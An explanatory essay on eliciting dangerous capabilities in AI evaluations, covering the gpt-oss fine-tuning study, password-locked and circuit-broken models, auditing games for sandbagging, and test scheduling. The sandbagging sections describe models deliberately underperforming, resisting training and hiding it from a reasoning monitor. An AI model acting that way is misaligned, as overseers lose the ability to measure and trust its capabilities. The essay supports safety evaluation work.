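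In this experiment, a tester with a helpful-only model and a web browser would have come within five points of the fully trained model's score on every biology test. This is good evidence that a developer can skip targeted fine-tuning and allow for its effect with a modest margin. A tester who used the released model would have been off by more than 70 points on the long-form questions, which is too much for any sensible margin to cover.

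The fully trained model scored up to 11 points below o3 on three of the four tests and was about level with it on practical knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss was a point ahead on that test, but their table shows it a point behind. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them, which strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. The ICLR 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

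Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. If every company releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could reach High through a series of releases that each looked harmless. A developer therefore also has to consider the model's absolute capability.

### Why the hacking scores barely moved

Training on hacking challenges slightly raised the model's score on professional-level challenges, but the increase was within the margin of error. The trained model scored three points lower than o3. None of the models tested could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

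Wallace and colleagues had a convincing explanation. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging how long its tools would take or giving up on promising approaches too early. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, a few hundred more puzzles did little to fix these habits.

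The researchers tried several other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker, using a variation on the usual formula for independent attempts:

*chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>α</sup></sup>*

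Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. If α is below 1, extra attempts help less than independent ones would. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

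These results may not apply to stronger models. Gaps in hacking knowledge could hold back a model that manages its time well and persists with good ideas, and training on hacking might then add much more. Alternatively, a stronger model's developer may already have trained it so heavily on similar tasks that further training would add little. The comparison with other open models is also out of date. According to AISI, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in its internal cyber evaluations in 2025, and the gap has narrowed since.

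### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. METR wrote in October 2025 that it had seen an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, and a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

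METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the test on faults in published procedures, which could decide whether a model counted as High because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. The review led OpenAI to strengthen this part of the experiment. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, and ran every model again. It also added the procedures with inserted errors to the training data, because METR wanted data that more closely resembled the test.

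OpenAI also clarified its assumptions about the attacker and reported separately how much of the improvement came from removing refusals. METR counted eight recommendations as implemented and an urgent one as partly addressed. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 suggestions. It declined to generate several answers and choose the best on every test, because it expected little further gain. That was a reasonable guess, but the scores might have been somewhat higher if it had.

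OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Biology training added 2.6 points on the test of published procedures, which left the model about 26 points below the expert score. But readers can't tell how far the model was from High, so they can't judge how large an error in the fine-tuning it would have taken to change OpenAI's decision.

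### More recent measurements

Several measurements from 2026 update the older estimates for scaffolding, but not those for targeted fine-tuning. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and found that the specialised coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than METR's default scaffolds. This suggests that a competent general scaffold can be enough, at least for tasks like these.

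Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger differences. They analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model with more than one scaffold. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy over a general-purpose one, and in some cases changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. But the same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. They recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running several scaffolds and keeping the best result.

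The two findings are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues used a single general-purpose scaffold as their baseline and considered cost as well as accuracy. A tester who uses one scaffold without comparing it to others could still badly underestimate a model.

Some models also stop working on a task too soon. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr cites a benchmark that gives AI agents ten hours to train another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. The gpt-oss model also tended to stop early. Better instructions or a loop that prompts the model to continue might recover some of the lost performance without changing the weights, so a tester should try them before attributing the whole gap to a lack of fine-tuning.

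### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

When fine-tuning raises a score a lot, the increase may reflect the training more than what the model could already do. For example, training a model on a billion tokens (word fragments) of virology papers would probably raise its score on a test of virology knowledge considerably, perhaps even if its pre-training data had included the same papers. Enough training of this kind might produce a high score on almost any test of knowledge. A critic can fairly ask whether the fine-tuning revealed a dangerous ability the model already had or gave it a new one.

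*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, and as creating one if it expands what the model can reach. A higher score does not show which has happened, and neither does the training method, since both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for the distinction, which may eventually make it easier to test by experiment.

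For a safety decision, though, the answer matters less than whether the people the developer is worried about could do the same training. Thieves could train a stolen model on the virology papers, but customers without fine-tuning access could not. Customers who can fine-tune through the developer's service fall in between. These services usually have moderation, but Bowen and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can readily get around it.

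Someone who had the weights would rarely lack the computing power to fine-tune them. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. OpenAI's model uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A single chip of the type OpenAI used could do that in roughly a day if it ran efficiently. Even 100 times as much training would take about 0.1% of the chip-hours in the original run.

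Data and skill are bigger obstacles. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their test seems to overstate what a novice could do alone. But the person who trains the model need not be the one who misuses it. Someone with the right skills could fine-tune an open model for legitimate research and publish the result, which a novice could then download. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and releases the weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case. For a developer about to publish weights, the relevant limit is therefore what any capable group might do and share, a much higher standard than what one criminal could do alone.

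The gpt-oss study provides only indirect evidence about the virology example. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in the model's pre-training and filtered out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They took this to suggest that further pre-training on biology might not give attackers a quick gain. But they did not try further pre-training, and they list restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might get better results than they did.

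Held-out tasks, which the tester keeps out of the training data, can show whether the model has learned a skill or only how to do the tasks it trained on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks METR uses to compare models have public descriptions, and that a company could easily raise its score by buying or generating similar training examples. The best held-out tasks differ from the training data in format or difficulty, not just wording.

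By this standard, the biology training taught gpt-oss little that carried over to other tests. It raised scores by 2.6 points on questions about faults in published procedures, the task most like its new training data, and by 1.1 points on questions about faults in unpublished procedures. On three of SecureBio's outside tests, scores changed by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7 points, according to Papernotes' figures. Differences this small could be due to chance, and they give no sign of a broad improvement in biology. Held-out tasks still can't show whether a model had an ability before fine-tuning, because it can also apply a newly learned skill to unfamiliar problems.

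Limiting the training and recording the score at several points helps with that. A sharp rise after a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, perhaps because it had been underperforming on purpose. A slow rise over thousands of examples looks more like learning. The developer can also use the curve to find the score at the amount of training an attacker could likely manage. Suppose the invented hacking model improves from 19 puzzles to 23 after training on 30 others, and reaches 25 only after several hundred. Since the capability threshold is 24, an attacker with 30 suitable puzzles would fall just short, and one with several hundred would pass it.

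A developer can also give the same training to a weaker model that is already public. If both models then score similarly, the training data probably supplies most of the skill, and withholding the stronger model would do little to stop an attacker who has that data. If only the stronger model improves, its own abilities contribute something that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, so their study cannot separate these explanations.

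## Whether fine-tuning works on a model that underperforms on purpose

In the gpt-oss study, training on the dangerous task added only a few points, but the elicitation gap could be far larger for a model that sandbags. In the worst case, this gap would equal the whole dangerous capability, and a safety buffer sized for ordinary models would not cover it. Supporters of targeted fine-tuning therefore often argue that even if it adds little to a cooperative model's score, it should recover the capability that a sandbagging model hides.

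*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways a model could sandbag without scheming. A dishonest developer could train it to fool its testers. A failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge could hide it instead. Training a model not to refuse might remove the open refusals but leave less obvious underperformance, in which case a helpful-only model could look cooperative and still perform below its full ability.

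### Why prompting can't settle the matter

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would elicit it. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself. It can ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but can't include a French dictionary. Under this definition, showing that a model lacks a capability is hard because nobody can try every prompt.

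Prompting also helps some models and harms others. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tested open models instructed to do badly on a general knowledge exam. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered a Mistral model's from 24% to 16%. A tester who had tried this only on the Mistral model would have concluded that it knew very little. Full fine-tuning on correct answers raised the Mistral model's average score to 68%.

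Training has an advantage here because it acts on the weights. Whenever the model gets a training example wrong, training adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely, whatever caused the mistake. The tester therefore doesn't need to know whether or why the model is underperforming.

### What a developer would have to show

Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting or modifying it, and comparing testers with attackers helps with this estimate. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do in real use if something there triggers behaviour that the test did not. The comparison doesn't help here, because the model may be able to do things that neither testers nor attackers know how to elicit. The tester instead needs a version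 of the model that performs at least as well on the dangerous task as the original ever would in use.

Clymer thinks prompting a helpful-only model can sometimes be enough. The developer lists the plausible reasons for underperformance, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of answering as a person would instead of as well as it can. Helpful-only training should remove any behaviour that shows up across many tasks. This probably includes an aversion to harmful tasks, which should disappear if the training includes some dangerous requests. Sandbagging on a few important tests might survive, so the developer would need separate evidence that it is unlikely. That evidence could be that the model is unable to do the reasoning sandbagging requires, or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models and fall off normally as questions get harder.

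When Clymer wrote, he thought models were barely on the edge of such reasoning. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues judged that frontier models already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires, including some awareness of being tested. Developers can therefore no longer rely much on the claim that their models aren't clever enough to sandbag.

If the developer can't show that sandbagging is unlikely, it has to train the model on the task and defend three claims about the training.

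One claim is that a model that would hold back on the test would also hold back on some of the training tasks, since otherwise the training has nothing to correct. This is easiest to defend when the developer draws both sets at random from one large pool. With a small pool, the training set may by chance include none of the tasks the model holds back on. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, split into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the task ends up in the test set. If it holds back on two, the chance that training misses both is 22%, and for three it is 8%. To support the claim, a developer therefore needs a large set of training tasks that closely resemble the test.

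This conflicts with the advice to use test tasks that differ from the training data in format or difficulty, which is meant to show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one. The more the tasks differ, the more easily a model can do well in training and hold back on the test. A developer worried about both problems probably needs two sets of test tasks, one similar to the training data and one less similar.

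The developer must also show that the training signal penalises underperformance. Demonstrations have to be at least as good as the model's own best work, or the model will learn to imitate something worse. In reinforcement learning, graders have to be able to tell when a model that could do better has given a mediocre answer. This is simple for a hacking puzzle and much harder for a research plan. Graders can partly compensate by taking more time, and could spend a week on something the model produced in five minutes. But this stops working once the model is far better than its graders.

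Finally, the developer must show that training removes the underperformance it penalises, and that the improvement carries over to the test tasks. Clymer is fairly optimistic about this, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. Training can remove refusals with very few examples, and it might remove sandbagging as easily. He also gives reasons for doubt. Good demonstrations are expensive, so the developer may not have enough. Training only slightly penalises a model that rarely holds back, yet those rare cases could determine whether it is dangerous. Some abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, might emerge without direct training, and fine-tuning might not elicit them. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, although people could suggest approaches and check that the model attempts them.

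All three claims must hold for fine-tuning to expose a hidden capability. If a developer is 90% confident in each claim, given the ones before it, the chance that fine-tuning exposes the capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that the model was hiding the capability, a low score after fine-tuning would still leave a 21% chance that it was.

### Password-locked models

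Researchers can't measure how well training removes real sandbagging, because they don't know what the model would have scored without it. But they can build a model whose true score they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

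For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model little to learn from. On code faults, fine-tuning never matched the model's score with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used.

Other experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues bear directly on Clymer's claims. Locked models fine-tuned on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama but often well below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit weapons and hacking skills. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the other subjects too, even when each had its own password,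 but demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never underperformed did little to unlock them.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. This recovered most of the performance on code, where the locked model was sometimes right by chance. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues later found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that models built to resist reinforcement learning could do so on some biosecurity and AI research tasks, although training on good examples quickly restored their performance.

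One objection is that the researchers added the lock as a thin layer over an already capable model, so it may have been unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training tiny models to compute sequences of simple functions, locking some from the beginning and others afterwards. Those locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The total was still small, but models of 18 million parameters are a very rough guide to a frontier model.

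*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more techniques on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. According to Jang and colleagues, methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a second kind of model using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen topics.

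In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reported results for both kinds of model. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Instruct" models, unlike base models, have been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
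| Better of two prompting methods | 57.8 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 28.1 |
| Better of two kinds of fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Retraining a few selected components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, prompting beat fine-tuning by 19 and 30 points. More data might well have closed the gap. The fine-tuning used few demonstrations, and the paper's three benchmarks are all multiple-choice exams, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. Even so, a developer can't assume that a quick fine-tuning run will reveal at least as much as a good prompt, so it should try both and keep the higher score.

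Fine-tuning results also varied from one run to the next. In the experiments with models told to do badly, full fine-tuning took Qwen3-32B to an average of 64% on the general knowledge exam, give or take 19 points, so a single low-scoring run could have looked like a real limit on what the model knew. The paper's own method finds the components whose coordination changes most when a model underperforms, then switches them off or retrains only those. This was more consistent than full fine-tuning in most comparisons. But the researchers found those components by comparing honest with underperforming behaviour, and a developer who merely suspects sandbagging may have no honest behaviour to compare.

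### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was sandbagging. A real tester wouldn't know this, so Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a blind contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless a password was present. The other three were not sandbagging, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, capture-the-flag hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses.

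For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. For another 80 person-hours, it could train each model on up to 16 demonstrations per test. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both Cedar and Oak, and at 50% or less for each of the others.

| Model | What it hid | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
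|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Skill on most of its tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Skill on the hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right without training and two with it, which is worse than guessing. The rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. Halfway through, it reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It was suspicious of Yew, which was a small, honest model padded to look like a larger one. Prompting had misled the team because scores moved unpredictably. The honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and even seemingly irrelevant prompts could raise scores.

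Training was much better at recovering performance than at identifying which models were underperforming on purpose. The team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. This brought Cedar above its password-unlocked level on every test where the team tried it. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

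Oak's deliberate underperformance accounted for only 13 points of the gain. The other 22 or so came either from fixing ordinary weaknesses in elicitation or from something the model learned from the demonstration. Keeping the best of many training checkpoints would also inflate the gain a little.

Training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on science questions, and an honest reference model gained ten on reasoning. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. A jump in score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging.

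These extra gains do little harm when a developer is deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, if an attacker could do the same training. If the worry is what the model might do by itself, a score that includes some new learning may overestimate the danger, which is the safer mistake. But a developer also wants to know whether its model deceives testers. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which a developer would miss if it only trained the sandbagging away.

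The results depended heavily on the type of training. Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points, because it underperformed on both tests. Training Oak on reasoning or coding did not improve its hacking score, because it had held nothing back on those tasks. This matches what Greenblatt and colleagues found with subjects they had never locked. It also explains why the blue team moved away from a correct answer, lowering its estimate from 93% to 49% after training Oak on other tasks had no effect on the hacking puzzles.

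Training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden performance from either sandbagging model, and it lowered most scores. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had reported some success with this method, but they often used training data much closer to the tests. The result is a concern for developers that rely on helpful-only models to deal with sandbagging, because those models are made with this sort of training.

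### Models that nobody built to sandbag

All of these models underperformed because researchers trained or instructed them to. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom, two of the auditing study's researchers, observe that password-locking has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, because in both cases some change in circumstances makes the model do better. The results should therefore apply fairly well to a model that seldom uses a skill it has, even if it has no motive to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues were cautious even about this case, because their models had practised doing the task well whenever the password appeared, which may have kept the skill easy to elicit. A skill that a model has never used in ordinary training could be harder to elicit.

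Generalising to a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals is a much bigger step, and it is unclear whether the experiments make such a model look easier or harder to deal with than it would be. Cedar and Oak had learned their behaviour directly and probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging. A model that had to work out for itself when to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. It might also respond to training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their good results with fine-tuning may not carry over for this reason.

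Clymer thinks success with several kinds of artificial sandbagging would be substantial evidence that fine-tuning works on real sandbagging, because it would support the general argument that training removes simple habits whatever their origin. The variety so far is limited, since Cedar and Oak both came from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and one team played the game once. Experiments of this kind can also show only that training recovers performance that the researchers already know how to produce, so none could include an ability that nobody could unlock by any means.

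Taylor and Bloom recommend that developers look into training models on the tested task before running dangerous-capability evaluations. This is good advice for hacking puzzles and exam questions, where correct demonstrations are easy to produce and skipping the training makes the score less reliable. It is harder to follow for a months-long biology project or an attack on a real company, because nobody may be able to provide a correct example or even grade an answer reliably. Demonstrations from another model can also disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. As the AI Security Institute points out, outside testers often have no permission to train the model, so in many cases only the developer can use the one method that worked.

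## What can be missed between tests and outside the tested domains

Even with perfect elicitation, a test covers only one version of the model and the dangers it was designed to detect. The model may improve before the next test, or gain an ability that nobody is measuring. How often and how broadly to test is therefore a separate question from how much effort to put into elicitation, although the same safety buffer has to cover shortfalls in both.

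### How much growth a buffer can absorb

Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed both its test interval and its buffer as multiples of effective compute, so the relationship is easiest to derive in that unit. Suppose a fully elicited model reaches the capability threshold at an effective compute of *T*, and the developer sets its alert threshold lower by a factor of *B*, at *T*/*B*. If testing leaves an elicitation gap of *g*, a model with effective compute *C* scores like a fully elicited model with *C*/*g*. The test therefore does not trigger an alert until *C* reaches *gT*/*B*.

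In the worst case, the developer tests just before the model gets that far and finds nothing. Effective compute then grows by a factor of *k* before the next test, to almost *gkT*/*B*. The alarm comes in time only if that is still below *T*, which means

*g* × *k* < *B*

This is the earlier rule for the size of the buffer, with multiplication in place of addition because the unit is now a ratio.

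Anthropic's figures were *B* = 6 and *k* = 4, so *g* had to stay below 1.5. This is demanding because Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single elicitation techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute. If the testers had missed one technique worth a factor of five, Anthropic would have needed either a buffer above 20 or, with a buffer of six, a test after every 1.2-fold increase in effective compute. Training could also continue while the tests ran. If effective compute grew another 1.2-fold before anyone acted on the result, *g* would have to stay below 1.25.

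The inequality assumes that the developer knows where the capability threshold lies on the compute scale, that scores contain no noise, and that ability rises smoothly with compute at the same rate in every domain. It also assumes that the elicitation gap is the same at every test, which there is good reason to doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tests to keep results comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, and that their scores in AISI's simulated networks would probably keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. A test with a fixed budget may therefore leave a wider gap with each generation of models.

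Sandbagging could widen the gap suddenly. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told two models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all the deliberate mistakes of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI did not see Astra hide sandbagging when the model knew about the monitor but was not told to hide it. Still, a buffer calculated for Sol would not have allowed for Astra's ability to do so.

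### Why compute is a poor clock

During pre-training, a developer can estimate effective compute from how well the model predicts text. Reinforcement learning makes this estimate less reliable because it can make a model much better at a task, such as finding software flaws, without making it better at predicting text. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) point out in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that reinforcement learning has also produced large, sudden gains in narrow domains. Two models with similar effective compute, as estimated from text prediction, may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

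Computation alone is no better a basis for scheduling tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. A company that scheduled its tests by computation alone would have tested no more often, even though its models were improving almost twice as much between tests.

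Effective compute is meant to include such gains, but a developer that has to infer them from capability scores must test the model to know whether it is due for testing. A sensible solution is to run automated tests that need few resources on every version and use the scores to decide when to run full evaluations, with a compute limit as a backstop.

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed shortening the intervals between tests as a training run grows, for example exponentially after 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Before using a new algorithm or dataset at full scale, developers would train a much smaller model with it and check for an unexpected jump in capability. This would keep *k* small late in a run, when the model is most likely to overtake its predecessors. The 10<sup>22</sup> threshold is out of date, and a small trial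 probably reveals little about skills learned through long reinforcement learning, but testing more often near the frontier still makes sense.

### What three or six months now amounts to

Testing at fixed calendar intervals avoids the problem of measuring compute, but the amount of progress in a month keeps changing. In the November 2026 METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

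According to METR (2026), the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a six-month interval allowed 1.8-fold growth, as much as a three-month interval allows now. Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month interval in 2024 may have looked modest then, but a company that kept the six-month interval would now see as much growth in each interval as used to take almost a year.

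These figures measure task length, so they can't be combined directly with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The same inequality works if the developer measures everything in task length. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, and the developer sets the alert threshold at eight hours, so that *B* = 5. The elicitation gap must then stay below about 1.6 if the developer tests every six months, but can be as large as 2.8 with tests every three months.

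The pace of the trend is fairly well established, but the length of task any one model can manage is not. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer, recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the models' task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the invented example, an error that large would use up most of the margin that testing every three months leaves for the elicitation gap, and would exceed the margin left by testing every six months.

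Growth may also be slower on messy real-world work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI show much slower growth between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to assume one growth rate for all tasks, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a model can often check for itself whether an attack has worked.

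A testing schedule can quickly go out of date, as AISI's estimates for hacking show. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that figure to 4.7 months, which raised the expected growth over six months from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helps in practice with discovering them.

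Even a careful testing schedule can fail to allow for a jump of that size. A developer that tested every three months and planned for three months of progress would have seen about ten months' worth. At AISI's February rate, task length would have increased 4.4-fold instead of 1.6-fold. The calculation is rough because the two organisations measured different things, but it gives an idea of how much extra buffer an irregular trend requires.

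Mythos Preview also improved between checkpoints that shared the same name. In AISI's first test, it became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Testing only when a new model came out would have missed this improvement.

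### How likely a test is to notice

The inequality assumes that a test always raises the alarm once a model's score is high enough. Bova and colleagues allow for tests that may miss an ability the model has. They place danger on a single scale from zero to ten and give the tests at each level a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect that level of danger. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Because a test never detects a level the model has not reached, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

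If the sensitivity *r* is the same at every level, the chance that all the tests miss a crossing, once the model is *d* levels past the threshold, is

*chance of a miss = e<sup>−rd</sup>*

In one example, the threshold is at level five and danger rises by one level per time step. Good tests, with a sensitivity of 2, detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 detect it about one and a half steps late, and have an 8% chance of not detecting it before the model reaches level ten.

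The results get much worse if the developer has few tests for the higher levels. When Bova and colleagues lowered the sensitivity to 0.1 above level six, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 40% with the weaker tests and about 10% with the good ones. Such a shortage is realistic. The longest task in AISI's main set of hacking tests takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks even with the limit on tokens. Running that set more often would reveal little about the longest task a model could complete.

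In their model, Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an old test gives the same result, so only tests for levels that the AI system has newly reached add information. Testing more often therefore doesn't make the developer more likely to eventually notice a crossing, but it shortens the wait until the next test, which can decide whether the developer notices in time.

Applying the formula to the alert threshold gives the chance of an advance warning. In the invented example below, the model gains one level a month and the safety buffer is three levels wide. The figures are the chance that the developer has raised the alarm by its last test before the model reaches the capability threshold. Each range runs from the least favorable test dates to the most favorable.

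| Sensitivity of the tests | A test every two months | A test every month |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.5) | 39% to 78% | 63% to 78% |
| Good (2) | 86% to 99.8% | 98% to 99.8% |

Good tests every two months are better than weak tests every month, even if the good tests are badly timed. This is a reason to spend on elicitation and harder tasks before adding test dates. Frequent testing is still useful protection against bad timing, especially for a developer whose tests are weak.

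Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests close to current ability and tests for more severe dangers. A developer that tests only near current ability falls further behind as models improve, while one that tests only at the threshold has no trend to warn it of approaching danger. Starting late also makes the tests harder to build, because the developer has less time and less information about what they should measure.

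The model by Bova and colleagues can't set an actual testing schedule, because it puts all dangers on one scale and leaves out false positives. They also found it hard to work out how sensitive METR's and Apollo Research's tests were from what had been published. A developer could estimate the sensitivity of its own tests by running them on password-locked models, though the hidden capabilities in these models may be unusually easy to elicit.

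### The warning before GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, the highest rating OpenAI had given any model for hacking ability was High, for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had run the latest tests over the previous few days and, with the help of expert assessments, had reached this conclusion the night before.

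OpenAI then restricted its own use of the model. It moved high-risk work into isolated environments, limited Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It monitored Astra for dangerous or misaligned actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements. (The company had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.)

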